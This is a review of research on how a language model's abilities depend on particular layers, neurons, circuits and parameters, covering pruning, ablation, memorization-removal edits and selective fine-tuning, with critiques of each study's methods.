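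Summarization looks robust in three of the models, but this depends on which layers are missing. When Shrestha and colleagues removed two layers from the end of Llama and retrained it, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summarization score. When they chose the two layers better, Llama kept 86% of its average score on the four written tasks and Qwen kept 90%. So a model can lose about 7% of its layers with a modest drop in scores, but removing a quarter seriously harms mathematics and programming.

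Pruning made the models worse at arithmetic even when they did not have to write a long answer. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by giving the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Intact Qwen gave the right digit 96% of the time, pruned Qwen 37%, and pruned and retrained Qwen 74%. When the models wrote free-form answers, the scores were lower, at 80%, 22% and 59%.

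Pruning did similar damage in a test with 200 Python expressions that each lacked one closing bracket. Qwen supplied the right bracket in 85% of cases when intact, 40% when pruned and 49.5% after retraining. Choosing at random among the three kinds of bracket would give about 33%.

More retraining improved the models but did not fully restore their performance. In the most favourable experiment, Shrestha and colleagues updated every parameter using solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. Qwen's score on the test problems rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Llama's rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the recovery. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%, but more than half of the solutions it trained on were wrong.

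In a separate experiment, they gave Qwen about ten times as much general retraining. It then retained 54% of its GSM8K score instead of 33%, but did worse on summarization and one of the programming tests, so its average barely changed. They also tested Minitron, a public model whose developers had removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After some further retraining, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. Its developers reported stronger results after several more stages of training, so these losses may be repairable with enough training.

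### Why multiple-choice tests can miss the damage

OLMo-7B still answered most science questions correctly after two super weights were removed, because it only had to rank the answers it was given. This probably also helped the pruned models on multiple-choice tests. But when a model has to write a long solution, each step must be good enough for the next to build on.

Qwen got 96% of simple sums right before pruning and 74% after retraining. If a problem needs four such calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, Qwen would solve 0.96⁴, or about 85%, of these problems before pruning and 0.74⁴, or about 30%, after retraining. Its actual GSM8K scores were 89% and 29%.

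The close match is partly luck, because calculation errors were not the main problem. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Faulty reasoning alone accounted for 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's. Arithmetic errors alone rose from 14 to 23, and they conclude that calculation errors make up a larger share of failures after pruning.

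However, the pruned model also made far more errors in total. If the samples are representative, errors caused by faulty reasoning alone rose from about 71 to 466 per 1,000 problems, while those caused by arithmetic alone rose from about 15 to 162. Most of the new errors therefore came from reasoning. The removed layers had contributed to reasoning, even though the model could still do fairly well on many multiple-choice tests without them.

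### Small circuits for single tasks

Engineers usually prune a model to get a smaller network that can still do many things. Interpretability researchers often look for the smallest part of a network that is enough to produce one narrow behaviour. They call this part a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

Because circuits in ordinary models tend to be large and tangled, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI in which most parameters had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, and most had eight layers with 2,048 channels in the residual stream.

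The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In others, it had to close the right number of brackets or remember whether a variable held a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. It fixed every channel outside the circuit at its average value over ordinary code.

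The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes (individual channels) and nine edges (nonzero parameters connecting them). One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another's output is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

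Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit for nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute it. As predicted, the intact model closed too few brackets after long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

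These explanations are impressive, but they cover very small abilities, such as using twelve nodes to choose between two quotation marks. The circuits are small partly because of the training method. Circuits in ordinary models were about 16 times larger at the same level of text prediction. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and making a model sparser without making it bigger lowers its ability.

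### Causal importance

Another approach is to look for small parts inside an ordinary trained network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each parameter matrix W into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from one direction in its input, vᵢ, and writes to one direction in its output, uᵢ. It may involve many neurons, and one neuron may belong to many subcomponents.

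They then define a subcomponent's causal importance for a particular input. It is unimportant if researchers can ablate it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. In symbols, subcomponent i has an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiply it by

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

where rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. If gᵢ is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If gᵢ is 0, it can have any strength from nothing to normal. The output must stay about the same for every combination of the r values.

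This is stricter than removing everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the logit of an answer and B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary circuit test might count both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the logit by 3, so they cannot both be unimportant. The definition works less well when subcomponents back each other up. If either of two is enough, one must count as important, but it could be either.

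Nobody can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained small networks to predict the importance values. They penalized high values and tested the predictions with random partial ablations. They had so far applied the method only to toy networks whose workings they largely knew. One of these had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions shared neurons. The method split the matrix feeding those neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, which ablating whole neurons would not have revealed.

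### Six parts or 150?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random ablations, they used an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

For example, given "The princess lost", the intact model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else removed. They found a set of six, which raised the probability to 89.5%. But when the algorithm chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six can produce "her" on their own, but they can't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words, so the rise to 89.5% doesn't show that the other subcomponents only get in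 the way.

A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 subcomponents, and even with these the model gave "her" a probability of only 44.3% in the worst case. The six are sufficient in the artificial setting where the rest of the model is switched off, but the 150 come closer to a list of what affects the prediction in the working model. The stricter test could still be too strict, because the search may exploit tiny effects that never matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and do not know how strict the test should be.

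They found 9,972 subcomponents in use across the model's ordinary text, but an average of only 205, or 2.1%, mattered at any one position. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance at each position raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, or about 26% higher perplexity. The intact model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Larger models may be harder to reduce this way. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

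### What a model uses at once and what it uses overall

A figure like 2.1% is the share of the model that matters for one prediction. The next prediction may depend on a different 2.1%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model matters overall.

Mixture-of-experts models make the difference easy to see. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token. Each of its layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them. If it picked at random, the expected share of a layer's experts in use at least once after t tokens would be

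1 − (1 − 8/128)ᵗ

That comes to 48% after ten tokens and 96% after 50. Real routers do not choose at random, so a text on one subject may use fewer experts, but a varied set of tasks could still use nearly all of them. Some of the experts used may not be needed, but a model that uses only a few experts at a time can't necessarily do without the rest. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also such a model, and removing half of its experts brought its MMLU score close to chance.

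The same arithmetic applies to circuits. Suppose each task needs 2% of a network. The share needed for all the tasks together depends on how much their circuits overlap:

| Overlap between circuits | 1 task | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every task uses the same 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Large: tasks share 1.8%, and each adds 0.2% of its own | 2% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Random: each task uses an independent 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
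| None: each task uses a separate 2% | 2% | 20% | 100% |

Only the first two rows resemble a small core that accounts for most of the performance. To determine which row applies, researchers have to compare the circuits for different tasks, not just find a tiny circuit for each one.

Bushnaq and colleagues made one such comparison, using "The prince lost his crown" as the second sentence. Its circuit for predicting "his" had 160 subcomponents, counting each one separately at each position in the text. It shared 95 of them with the 150-subcomponent circuit for "her", so the two circuits together used 150 + 160 − 95 = 215. The second sentence added 65 subcomponents even though it is almost identical to the first. Two circuits for unrelated tasks would probably share less.

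*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single parameter can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In the sparse model that closes quotations, the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine.

Adding up circuits also assumes that each one still works when the others are present. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this fails. Someone could invent a separate set of parameters for every input, each of which produces the right output when all the others are off. Every set would be small and sufficient for its own input, but together they would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from them about how the original network works. If each circuit keeps working whichever parts outside it are on, then two circuits switched on together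 should still give both answers.

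## Removing one ability while sparing another

A model could need most of its parameters to store facts and only a few to reason. This is the strongest current form of the claim that a small part of a network is responsible for its intelligence. If it is right, researchers should be able to damage a model's knowledge without harming its reasoning.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls the reasoning part of a model the "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that training on internet text does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds small algorithms into the network that make the model intelligent. He wants to remove most of the knowledge, keep the algorithms, and have the model look up facts when it needs them.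 In an earlier post, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he imagined such a model with a few billion parameters.

In the interview he guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters, a thousandth of the roughly one trillion he estimated for the leading models. His main reason was that most internet text is "total garbage", so a model has to be huge to compress it, and most of that compression is memory work. A model trained on cleaner text, or taught by a larger model, could be far smaller. He also thinks that memory gets in the way of finding general patterns. Language models can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person can do, and he suspects that people generalize partly because they are bad at memorizing.

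Patel thought a billion parameters was too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion parameters. Karpathy replied that a core should need at least a billion to do anything interesting. He added that it would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up could not reason internally.

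Neither of them had an experiment to support a number. They were also guessing how small a model someone could train in the future, not how a trained model works now. Even if a billion-parameter model could reason as well as a trillion-parameter one, the larger model might still spread its reasoning over most of its parameters.

Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge so cleanly. People learn a technique from concrete examples and need a lot of practice before they can apply it generally. The examples may be "load-bearing", meaning that a model without them would lose the technique too. He also cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs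 broad abstractions and a small model has no room for them, the core can't be small.

The second objection would hold even if the core contained no facts. The first may apply only to learning, since a child can learn to add by counting apples and later forget the apples. Removing stored knowledge from a trained model tests whether the model still needs it, but not whether the model could have learned to reason without it.

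### How recall and reasoning change with size

Some facts are almost impossible to compress. If all we know about a university is that it was founded in the last 500 years, storing the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits, and reasoning can't reduce that. Estimates of how much language models can store range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such dates, and nothing else.

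Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how recall depends on size, using about 1,300 questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit was

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, so a model needed roughly four times as many to gain 10 points.

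Newer models were no better at recall than older ones of the same size. Other researchers had reported that the number of parameters needed for a given score on general benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If recall had followed that trend, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Letting a model reason before it answered added only 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions.

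Models of a fixed size now score much higher on more general tests. Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got about 44% on MMLU, while a recent Gemma model 58 times smaller gets about 65%. But MMLU tests both knowledge and reasoning, so its scores don't measure either one separately.

Bojie Li's first version also used the fitted line to estimate undisclosed model sizes, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two faults. First, the code raised any negative average score within a difficulty level to zero. Wrong answers lost a point, so small models, which guess a lot, should have scored below zero. Second, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers.

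The scoring fault matters because it flattens the line, reducing the rise in average scores between the smallest and largest models from 0.90 to 0.52. On the steeper line, a given lead over the largest open models implies fewer extra parameters. Correcting both faults reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, but Sturgeon and Chan do not trust that figure either. Bojie Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper no longer deducts points for wrong answers, and gives a range of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

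The dispute is about extrapolating to secret models. Sturgeon and Chan confirmed that recall rises steadily with size and that newer models recall no more than older ones of the same size. They also confirmed that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters recalls about as much as an ordinary model of that size, so its facts are spread across parameters that are idle most of the time.

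This is good evidence that knowledge takes up many parameters, as Karpathy thinks, but we can learn little from it about how many reasoning takes up. Bojie Li writes the number of parameters as a sum of three shares, for facts, skills and language. Scaling data can't show that these shares exist, because one parameter may serve all three purposes.

### Removing low-curvature directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the division inside a trained model. They relied on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error grows as its parameters move away from their trained values. For a small move of size ε in some direction,

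rise in error ≈ ½ × curvature × ε²

Reciting a memorized passage requires precise parameter values, so the error on that passage has high curvature in some directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction helps with all of 1,000 texts and has a curvature of 1 on each, while another helps with only one memorized text and has a curvature of 100 on that text and 0 on the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and spare what many texts have in common.

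The researchers tested this on OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each feed-forward matrix W, they recorded the incoming vectors a and the gradients g of the error at the matrix's output.
2. They averaged these into two smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. A method called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) estimates the curvature from A and G alone. An exact calculation would need a number for every pair of parameters.
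3. They found the main directions (eigenvectors) of each, vⱼ for A with strengths μⱼ, and uᵢ for G with strengths λᵢ. Every pair makes one direction in W, uᵢvⱼᵀ, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
4. They rewrote W as a weighted sum of these directions, kept the ones with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and deleted the others.

For example, if the strengths are 3 and 1 for G, and 4 and 1 for A, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. The first is already 60% of the total, so the method deletes the other three directions. Keeping 60% of the curvature can therefore mean keeping a much smaller share of the directions, in this case one of four.

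They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and compared the edited model's scores with the original's:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

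For the last row, they gave the model the start of a passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. Before the edit, it did so 99.9% of the time. Afterwards, it recited 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. After editing with a rival method, which needs examples of memorized text to determine what to delete, the model still recited 60% of the quotations.

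The edited model could still answer open-book questions by finding the answer in a passage, so its trouble with closed-book questions probably came from impaired recall. Accuracy also fell more for rare facts than for common ones. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

Arithmetic is harder to classify as memorization or reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the model has to find the total. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its sums or had precise machinery for arithmetic that it needs for few texts. If it had such machinery,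 the edit damaged a kind of reasoning.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. On MMLU-Pro, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score started at a similar 26.1% and ended at 26.3%. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the model kept only about 43% of its mathematics score, compared with 67% before the subtraction.

Guessing may also inflate the logic scores. In one true-or-false logic problem that the researchers present as an improvement, the original model answered "True" and the edited model correctly answered "False". But the edited model made two mistakes that happened to cancel out. It claimed that "False or not (True)" is true, and it changed an "or" to an "and".

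Researchers made the memorized part easier to identify in an image classifier by giving 10% of its training images random labels, which it could only memorize. After a similar edit, the model gave the random label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So deleting memories can help a network generalize, as Karpathy suspects, at least when the memories are false.

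These results don't isolate a compact core for reasoning. The edit changed six of OLMo-2's 96 feed-forward matrices and none of its attention heads, so the reasoning could be almost anywhere in the rest of the model. The researchers chose those layers by searching for a good trade-off between forgetting and general performance, and perplexity on ordinary text still rose by about 20%. Nobody has shown that the same edit works throughout a model, or in one much larger than 7 billion parameters. The edit also shows only that logic can survive damage to recall. The double dissociation that neuropsychologists look for would need a second edit that damaged logic and spared recall.

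### Different neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides double dissociations between kinds of reasoning. The researchers tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. Each task used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

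They ranked neurons with the gradient formula for predicting the effect of a swap between the two problems, which passes over fixed references such as massive activations. They then swapped the values of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured accuracy on each of the others:

| Area from which the neurons came | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that area | Accuracy lost on tasks in other areas |
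|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each group of neurons mattered most for its own area, so the results can't simply reflect some tasks being easier to disrupt. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else. This suggests the groups in the larger models reflect more than shared vocabulary.

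These results count against the idea of a single core. The most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks came from the same area, and by 3.0% when they came from different areas. A general reasoning mechanism might still exist in the attention heads, which the study did not examine, or in neurons that do the same thing for both versions of a problem. The study also doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge. One physical task depends on knowing that a calm lake reflects more sunlight than ploughed earth, so some of the "physical reasoning" neurons may store such facts.

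### Neurons that hurt a task

A few neurons can also matter because they make a model perform worse. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for both helpful and harmful neurons in three models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used four-option multiple-choice questions for four tasks: recognizing names, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a neuron would not look helpful just because it favoured a particular letter.

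Each intervention changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B. Silencing neurons that helped and doubling the output of neurons that hurt cut the model's accuracy by about half on average. Doubling the output of the helpful neurons and silencing the harmful ones raised accuracy by 16.7% of its original value. Changing random neurons made almost no difference.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best. In a separate comparison, silencing only harmful neurons produced smaller gains of 10.8% in Llama-2-7B and 3.7% in Llama-2-13B.

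Li, Pang and colleagues found that the same neuron could help with one task and hurt another, so deleting a harmful neuron to improve sentiment judgements might make the model worse at other tasks. A list of the neurons that matter for intelligence would therefore depend on which tasks were tested.

### Language in models and brains

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same comparison to select units in language models. Ablating these units impaired performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units.

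*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the selected units may include outlier neurons, and that setting those to zero would harm every ability, not just language. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids most of this problem by swapping values instead of zeroing them, and by checking that performance on tasks outside language was preserved.

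Their result resembles the finding by Woolgar and colleagues that damage to the brain's language system did not predict a loss of fluid intelligence. But the comparison is imperfect because the models must have kept some language ability. Many of the reasoning problems were written in ordinary English, and the models still solved most of them. After the language neurons were disrupted, the models mostly reasoned as before but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. The neurons probably control how a model phrases its output more than how it understands a question.

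Damage to particular parts of a network can cause specific faults even when the network's abilities are distributed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) matches ablations of different components to different kinds of error seen in aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, but concludes that language generation is densely entangled and spread across the network.

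Other researchers have compared models with brains directly, by using a model's internal vectors to predict brain activity in people processing language. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers ablated a core of about 1% of the parameters that several languages share. This made the predictions much worse, but that could reflect general damage to the model. Ablating parameters important for one language was more informative, because it left the model's overall function intact and mainly worsened predictions of brain responses in native speakers of that language.

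How selective such parts look also depends on how researchers find them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons in 17 models by their output multiplied by the gradient. Ablating the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating those selected for English did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese in 12 of the 17. The asymmetry reversed under a different measure of importance, so the apparent difference between the languages came largely from the ranking method.

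## Training only the parts that seem to matter

Researchers can also test a set of parameters by training it instead of removing it. They fine-tune a trained model, which means they continue training it on a task, but let only the parameters in that set change. If the set is responsible for the ability, fine-tuning it should improve the model about as much as fine-tuning every parameter, and more than fine-tuning a random set of the same size.

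Removing parts of a network can't provide this kind of evidence. An improvement is harder to get by accident than a collapse, because there are far more ways to break a network than to improve it.

If training one part of a network improves an ability, that doesn't prove the ability is located there, because training other parts might have worked just as well. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, separately trained individual layers of a model that controls a robot arm. For several of the 18 layers that generate movements, training that layer alone worked about as well as training the whole network. On one task, the final success rate was between 88% and 95% whichever of the 18 they trained. Training one layer also changed where later, frozen layers directed their attention, so the improvement involved more of the network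 than the trained layer.

A failure to learn is ambiguous too, because the parameters may have been trained with steps of the wrong size. The size of each step, or how far it moves the parameters, depends on the learning rate, which the researcher chooses, and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. A learning rate that works for one set of parameters may prevent another from learning.

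### Synergy and redundancy

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) chose a group of components by how its members share information. They then used removal, noise and training to test whether this group matters more than the rest.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is their exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. We learn nothing about Y from either flip alone, but both together determine it exactly. This bit of information is synergistic, because it is available only from the two together. If X₁ and X₂ are instead both copies of Y, either one is enough, and the information is redundant.

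| | Information from X₁ alone | From X₂ alone | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the exclusive or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| X₁ and X₂ are copies of Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In general, the information from both sources has four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The information that X₁ alone provides about Y is the redundancy plus the part unique to X₁, and likewise for X₂. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so we need a separate rule for redundancy. For each value of Y, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the smaller of the amounts of information that X₁ and X₂ provide about it, then average the results.

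Redundancy in this sense is related to having backups but differs from it, because two heads may carry the same information even if neither can perform the other's function.

### Ranking attention heads

The researchers gave several language models 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars. As a model wrote 100 tokens in response to each prompt, they recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how well the two sizes at one token predicted the two sizes at the next, and how much of that information stayed synergistic or redundant from one token to the next.

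They averaged these values over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. If higher rank numbers mean larger values, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the lowest-scoring were in the early and late ones. In a model with a billion parameters, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

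The measure uses only the size of each head's output, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification, and scores how well those sizes predict later ones. It captures little of what the heads contribute to an answer. A pair can score highly without combining any facts about the question, so the case for a "synergistic core" of intelligence depends on the experiments that follow.

### Damaging and training the synergistic heads

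In the first experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. In all four models, the probabilities moved further than when they removed heads in random order. One of the four was a mixture-of-experts model, in which they ranked and removed experts instead of heads.

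Next, they added random noise to the parameters of the 25% most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

The researchers trained only the more synergistic half of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They then repeated the comparison with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

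With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half did best, beating the random half by a Hedges' g of about 1.4 and the redundant half by about 5.0. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, with a small correction for sample size. A large g can therefore describe a small gain in accuracy. If repeated runs typically differed by half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 would mean an advantage of 0.7 points, and a g of 5.0 would mean 2.5 points. With five runs in each group, the advantage over random heads has a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05.

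Supervised training showed no significant difference between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training mostly makes a model memorize, which it can do in any part of the network, while reinforcement learning makes it generalize. But they used different problems for the two kinds of training, so the data may explain part of the contrast. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model both ways on the same problems. Supervised training made larger changes overall than reinforcement learning did, and affected the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers more. Another possible explanation is that supervised training depends more on those blocks, so it matters little which half of the heads can learn.

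### Synergy or depth?

None of these controls matched the heads by layer. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle of the network and the redundant ones near the ends, so comparing the two groups also compares middle layers with outer ones. The random half was spread over all the layers.

Depth could plausibly explain the training result, because several studies find that reinforcement learning affects layers unevenly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reorganized a closely related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly around layer 12 and left the early and late layers fairly stable. In models that process images and text, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning eliminated the gains, while freezing the early layers did no harm. Depth also matters when layers are removed.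 *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that removing a few critical layers cut math accuracy by as much as 80%, and that the same layers stayed critical after further training.

If the middle layers learn most from reinforcement learning regardless of synergy, training any heads there might have worked better than training heads near the first or last layers. A better test would compare training the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer with training the less synergistic half. If the more synergistic half still gave better results, depth could not explain the difference.

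### Training only keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned the keystone neurons whose removal makes models collapse. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems with solutions. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on 10,000 examples to recognize unsafe requests. Each time, they compared updating every parameter with updating only the keystone neurons:

| Model and test | Original | All parameters trained | Only keystone neurons trained |
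|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 49.6% | 31.4% | 51.2% |
| 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.4% | 70.1% | 84.3% |
| 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 70.9% | 62.5% | 69.8% |
| 8B, recognizing unsafe requests | 71.5% | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| 1B, competition mathematics | 23.6% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| 1B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| 1B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 41.1% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
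| 1B, recognizing unsafe requests | 52.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |

Training only the keystone neurons beat full training on every test in the table. In mathematics, though, full training made the larger model much worse, so the original model also beat the fully trained one. Training only the keystone neurons improved on the original by just 1.6 points in competition mathematics, or eight of the 500 problems. The results for the smaller model and for unsafe requests are more impressive, because full training helped there and training only the keystone neurons helped more.

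But Ji and colleagues did not train an equal number of random neurons for comparison. Updating few parameters limits the damage training can do, whichever parameters they are, so training random neurons might have worked just as well.

It is also unclear how much the keystone neurons changed. Ji and colleagues report an average change of 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ per parameter in the larger model, over 5,000 times smaller than under full training, and conclude that a slight recalibration was enough. This is surprisingly small, because their optimizer normally moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They may have included the frozen parameters in the average. If only 0.0072% of the parameters could change, the average change among those would then be about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than under full training.

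### Training only super weights

Subramanian and colleagues got the opposite result with single parameters. They trained OLMo-1B on 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy, the four-option science test, and varied which parameters could change:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and the parameters next to them | About 36,864 | 25.59% |
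| Random positions in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the same layers | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the super weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The same happened in OLMo-7B, where accuracy fell from 73.3% to about 26%.

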